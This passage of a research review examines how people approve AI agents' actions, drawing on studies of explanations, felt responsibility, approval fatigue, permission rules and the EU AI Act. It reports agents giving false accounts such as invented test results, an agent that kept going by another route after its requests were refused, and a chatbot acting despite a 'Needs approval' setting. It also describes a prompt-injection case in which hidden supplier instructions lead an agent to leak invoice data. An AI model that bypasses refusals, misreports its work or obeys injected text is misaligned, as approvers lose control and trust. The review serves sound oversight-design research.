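Explanations could improve checking without changing how anyone feels, by showing people where to look. The experiment in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) gave explanations a good opportunity to do this. Its 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants, saw an algorithm's score for each one and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were wrong too. One counted an above-average final grade and fluent English against the applicant, which anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have noticed.

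Participants did notice that something was wrong, as their ratings were on average 27 points from the inaccurate scores and 15 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. The charts made almost no difference when the scores were accurate. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5), although the charts had not made the inaccurate scores seem more surprising.

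The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores. It also came from an exploratory analysis, after the researchers' prediction about explanations had failed. It is still a warning for designers, because these charts, like Dana's original rationale, contained the evidence of the error.

Explanations may add nothing for experts. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested dose changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice. When doctors also saw the features behind the suggestion, the average change was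 85 ml an hour. They spent about the same time on each case either way (79 and 83 seconds). They rated the explanations not very useful, but these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the AI. Several thought the listed features made no physiological sense. Since sepsis has no agreed correct dose, the experiment can't show whether anyone prescribed better.

One reason explanations do so little may be that people hardly read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. Some may have read it and thought it absurd. But people also spent less than five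 seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases. They spent about half as long on it when it agreed with their first choice as when it did not, and it agreed with everyone's in the case with the hidden instruction.

When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. With explanations written as text, people with no experience of AI switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong. The text was very persuasive but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers tested text in a later round and with a different AI from the one used without explanations. Overall, participants' final answers were right 72% of the time. They would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

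Explanations that argue against the AI's answer have worked better. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Showing them every time helped less.

### From explanation to responsibility to checking

Designers who expect explanations to work through responsibility assume that an explanation makes the approver feel more responsible and that feeling more responsible makes her check more carefully.

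Randomised evidence on whether explanations change how responsible people feel is indirect and inconclusive, since neither the mushroom experiments nor the car experiment asked participants how responsible they felt. Randomised experiments have tested more directly whether responsibility makes people check more carefully, but the results are mixed. Accountability helped in some of the early experiments but made no significant difference to the pilots or in Kupfer and colleagues' study. Researchers in those studies changed what people expected or read, and could not change the feeling of responsibility itself. The evidence about that feeling is correlational, and includes the pilots' reports and Matschak and colleagues' finding that people who held the AI more responsible followed more of its wrong advice.

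Even if explanations affect felt responsibility and felt responsibility affects checking, the combined effect could be very small. Suppose an explanation raises felt responsibility by 0.14 standard deviations, the rough estimate for self-blame from the mushroom experiments, and each standard deviation of felt responsibility raises checking by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a generous assumption. The explanation would then raise checking by 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042 standard deviations through this route. An experiment would need about 9,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The explanation's direct effect on checking could easily be larger, because explanations can persuade people as well as inform them.

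People can accept responsibility and still not pay attention. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes studies of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but the more they trusted it, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to finish in December 2027, varies people's accountability for an AI's errors separately from their trust in it.

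### The costs of making approvers feel responsible

An approver who worries about blame may refuse good proposals. Suppose Dana, in the earlier example, refused all 40 proposals that her agent marked 70%. She would block 20 mistakes but also 20 correct actions. That could be sensible if the actions were irreversible, but wasteful if she could have told them apart with a minute's checking. Fear of blame can also push people towards approving, as it may have done with the bail judges in Kentucky.

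Pressure can also make judgement worse. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate use of AI advice. The managers reported what they would do, so this is weaker evidence than observed decisions. Haduong and Smith also note that the combined harm from several sources of stress can be greater or less than the sum of their separate effects. An approver with a queue of prompts and a deadline is already under time pressure when someone reminds her that she is accountable for the result.

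A company could easily add "You are responsible for this decision" to every approval prompt. If approvers then agreed that they were responsible but checked no more carefully than before, the main effect would be to make it easier for the company to blame them. That blame would be least fair to an approver who could not see the order dates, or whose refusal would not have stopped the closures.

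## How should approval of AI agents' actions be designed?

Besides reminding approvers that they are responsible, designers can change how often an agent asks for approval, what the approver sees and what happens after a refusal. Researchers have begun to test such changes with people who approve agents' actions. None of the tests described below measured how responsible the approvers felt, so any advice about responsibility has to rely on the experiments with drones, mushrooms and loan applications.

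### What people approve today

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as which folders the agent could open, and 14 let users write rules.

When a Claude Code user chooses to allow similar commands without being asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that usually still applies in later sessions on the same project. According to Anthropic's documentation, a plain "No" normally stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

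Many users now see few prompts of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most of its subscription plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve actions. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps.

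Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, before that change. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic review that they could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with a permission set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it operates. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can make users think they have more control than they do.

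### Why people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Most commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan is also a way to ask for a better one, so these figures don't prove that users approve actions carelessly or read plans carefully.

Anthropic commissioned a more informative experiment. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval prompt whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only about 17% even early in a session, so approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that develops when prompts are frequent, can't be the main explanation. Fatigue does seem to have contributed, because refusals fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers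 were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automated check.

Public reports of real damage show two ways approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by turning on what users call "YOLO mode" to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains. People seldom report approvals that went well, so these figures can't show how often approval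 fails. But in about three-quarters of the 105 cases, a better-worded prompt would probably not have helped, because nobody was reading prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Interviewees approved quickly because the request looked familiar, a deadline was close, or the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. One said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

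The same people take more care when an action looks dangerous or strange. In the survey, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If a request involved deletion, 69% were less willing to approve it, and 23% would never allow it. One interviewee asks the agent why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally.

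Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings suggest that a sense of what is at stake may not be enough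 to make approvers read prompts.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

In the experiments on responsibility, people made a handful of decisions, or at most a few dozen, and in the drone experiment every video contained an emergency. An agent can generate hundreds of prompts in one session, nearly all harmless. Suppose Dana answers 100 prompts a day and one in 500 is dangerous. In a five-day week she will see, on average, one dangerous prompt and 499 for which "yes" is the right answer, so checking will almost never seem to have been worth the trouble.

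Mistakes with agents can also be permanent, whereas a study participant who misjudges the price of a car loses nothing. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described an irreversible total or partial loss.

The largest difference between laboratory studies and approval prompts may be who writes the explanation. In the laboratory, researchers supply it and know whether it is accurate. On an approval prompt, the agent under review may write it, and it may be false. Where the reports described an agent's reaction to the harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. Those accounts came after the harm, but approvers have no better way to check the reasons an agent gives on a prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of 115 respondents had doubts about what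 agents claimed to be doing, yet 42% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or information overload.

### Showing what an action adds up to

Some actions look harmless unless the approver knows what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval prompt doesn't show that the action breaks the original instruction.

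The alternative prompt quotes the user's instruction and names the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect, which is that sending the attachment would give the auditor material from the raw rows. The approver can open the recorded events behind each statement. A separate monitor keeps those records, so the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions, 20 people to each. Everyone made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

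| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both versions resulted in seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

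Half of the requests in this test were unsafe, a much higher share than normal. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the test, switching from the short description to the consequence prompt would prevent about three unsafe approvals and cause about 58 more refusals of harmless requests. That would be worthwhile for payments but a bad idea for test suites. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become less alert, which would shrink both numbers.

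Hossain and colleagues measured participants' decisions, comprehension, workload and confidence, but not how responsible they felt. Participants saw only correct statements. If the monitor missed a step, the prompt could sound confident but be incomplete, and the researchers recommend testing whether people would notice.

### Rules written in advance

Users could also settle some decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on. A third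 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they still had to decide on most actions themselves, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

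The difference from the group that approved every action held up after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the automated reviewer did not. Yan added extra participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, which weakens the randomisation, though the original random sample gave a similar result. These approvals may not all have been mistakes, since someone might be glad of $12 travel insurance they never requested. But in 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

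People who wrote rules were more permissive, perhaps because choosing "ask" felt like the cautious part of the job and made the prompt itself seem less important. The experiment can't test this guess, and Yan didn't ask about felt responsibility. Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the rule writers and the others, although the rule writers stopped far fewer unrequested actions than people who approved actions one at a time.

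### One payment, five prompts

Suppose another agent at Dana's pharmacy pays suppliers and is about to send $8,400 to Northway, a wholesaler. The pharmacy does owe the money, but yesterday a fraudster posing as Northway emailed new bank details, and the agent accepted them. The middle three prompts in the table each add one line to the bare command.

"Tested" means researchers have measured the outcome with people approving agents' actions. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from another kind of task. "Guessed" means there is an argument but no evidence.

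| Prompt | Likely effect on felt responsibility | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare command:** "pay invoice 2231, 8400, account 4471" | Weak, because the click feels like paperwork (guessed) | Poor (tested) |
| **Recommendation:** "You should pay Northway $8,400 today." | Little change (guessed) | Slightly worse (inferred) |
| **Rationale:** "The invoice matches your order and is due today." | Little change on average (inferred) | No better, perhaps worse (inferred) |
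| **Confidence score:** "97% confident." | Lower with a high score, higher with a low one (guessed) | Worse with a high score, better with a low one (inferred) |
| **Consequences, reversibility and an alternative:** "This sends $8,400 to an account Northway has never used. The bank cannot recall it. You can hold it until tomorrow at no cost and phone Northway." | Stronger (inferred) | Better (partly tested) |

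Anthropic's testers saw something like the bare command, and they nearly always approved. Adding a recommendation tells Dana little, because she can already assume that the agent recommends any command it submits for approval. The recommendation may still discourage her from looking further, as when students followed an automated aid's wrong instructions despite having accurate instruments in front of them.

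Everything in the rationale is true, but it draws attention to the invoice when the problem is the bank account. The confidence score might be perfectly calibrated across thousands of invoices and still wrongly reassure Dana about this one. The estimate for felt responsibility comes from the mushroom experiments, which measured self-blame and found little or no change. The estimate for checking comes partly from the experiment on job applicants' scores, in which charts kept people closer to the wrong numbers.

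The last prompt shows her a fact she can recognise as odd and gives her something useful to do about it. Hossain and colleagues tested stating consequences, but not adding reversibility or an alternative. The prediction about responsibility rests on the drone experiment, in which people with one option felt less responsible than people with two. Researchers could compare all five prompts, ask people how responsible they feel before revealing the outcome, and count how many open the supplier's record.

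### Asking less often

An agent should ask for approval of fewer actions, mainly those that are hard to undo. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36% of the agent workflows in a public collection included human approval, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions or changes to live systems. It recommends putting the human check on the irreversible step because users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

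Software can make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Such a file system would protect Dana's customer records, but it can't reverse a payment or the disclosure of a password to a stranger.

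With fewer prompts, something else makes more of the decisions. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person can hardly be held responsible for approving an action she never saw. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but agreed to more of the unrequested actions. Even so, a person who catches one dangerous command in 20 after a long run of prompts offers very little protection, and an organisation that relies on her is less safe than it thinks.

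### Making "no" a real answer

Refusing an action should stop it, and the approver should know what happens next. Salerno and colleagues heard from a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish "don't do this" from "don't attempt anything that requires this". Dana might need the second option if the agent responded to a refused payment by splitting it in two.

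However, more options can make decisions worse. In the drone experiment, the people with only one option made the most correct choices. An agent that has to offer alternatives may also invent poor ones that make its own proposal look good. Designers can avoid much of this by offering a pause instead of a list of alternatives. Choosing "Hold until tomorrow" requires no expertise and leaves everything as it was, provided that the prompt accurately states any consequences of waiting. If Northway charges a late fee, Dana should see the amount.

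### Judging before reading the agent's reasons

For a few serious actions, the approver could form a view before seeing the agent's case. Dana might see the invoice and the supplier's record, enter the account she expects to pay, and only then see the agent's proposal. A mismatch would be hard to overlook. Making her own judgement first might also make the decision feel more like hers, although that is a guess. People who judge her decision afterwards may also be more lenient, as mock jurors were towards the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's alert.

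Asking approvers for an initial judgement may have limited benefit. In the experiments on car prices, logic puzzles and student dropouts, participants all gave their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Asking works better when it produces something the software can compare, such as an account number, than an opinion the approver can quietly revise. It also takes time, and nobody will do it 100 times a day, so it depends on having already cut the number of prompts.

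### Saying who answers for what

Dana can't tell from "You are responsible for this decision" which parts of it are hers. A better statement would make Dana responsible for checking whether the pharmacy owes the money, the bookkeeper for confirming changes to suppliers' bank details, and the software company for the accuracy of the facts on the prompt. Dana would then know what to check, and after the fraud her manager would know to ask the bookkeeper how the new account got into the records.

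The objection is that the organisations that write these statements have an interest in assigning as much responsibility as possible to the approver, which would make her a moral crumple zone with her own written consent. One safeguard is to hold an approver responsible only for what she can see and change from the prompt. If Dana can't open the history of the supplier's bank details, the pharmacy shouldn't hold her responsible for them. These statements also don't determine legal liability, which a court may divide differently.

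### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

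Of the five payment prompts, the fifth comes closest to what the article requires, though the article doesn't require overseers to feel responsible or every prompt to include a rationale or confidence score. A stream of bare commands might satisfy the wording about overriding, since each one has a "No", but it is hard to see how someone who refuses only one in 20 dangerous commands is overseeing effectively.

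These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date that law took effect. The part of the Act containing Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products. The 2027 date would probably apply to an agent that rejects job applicants. An agent that pays a pharmacy's suppliers or tidies its customer database is probably not high-risk, so the software company and Dana's employer can decide how to design her prompts.
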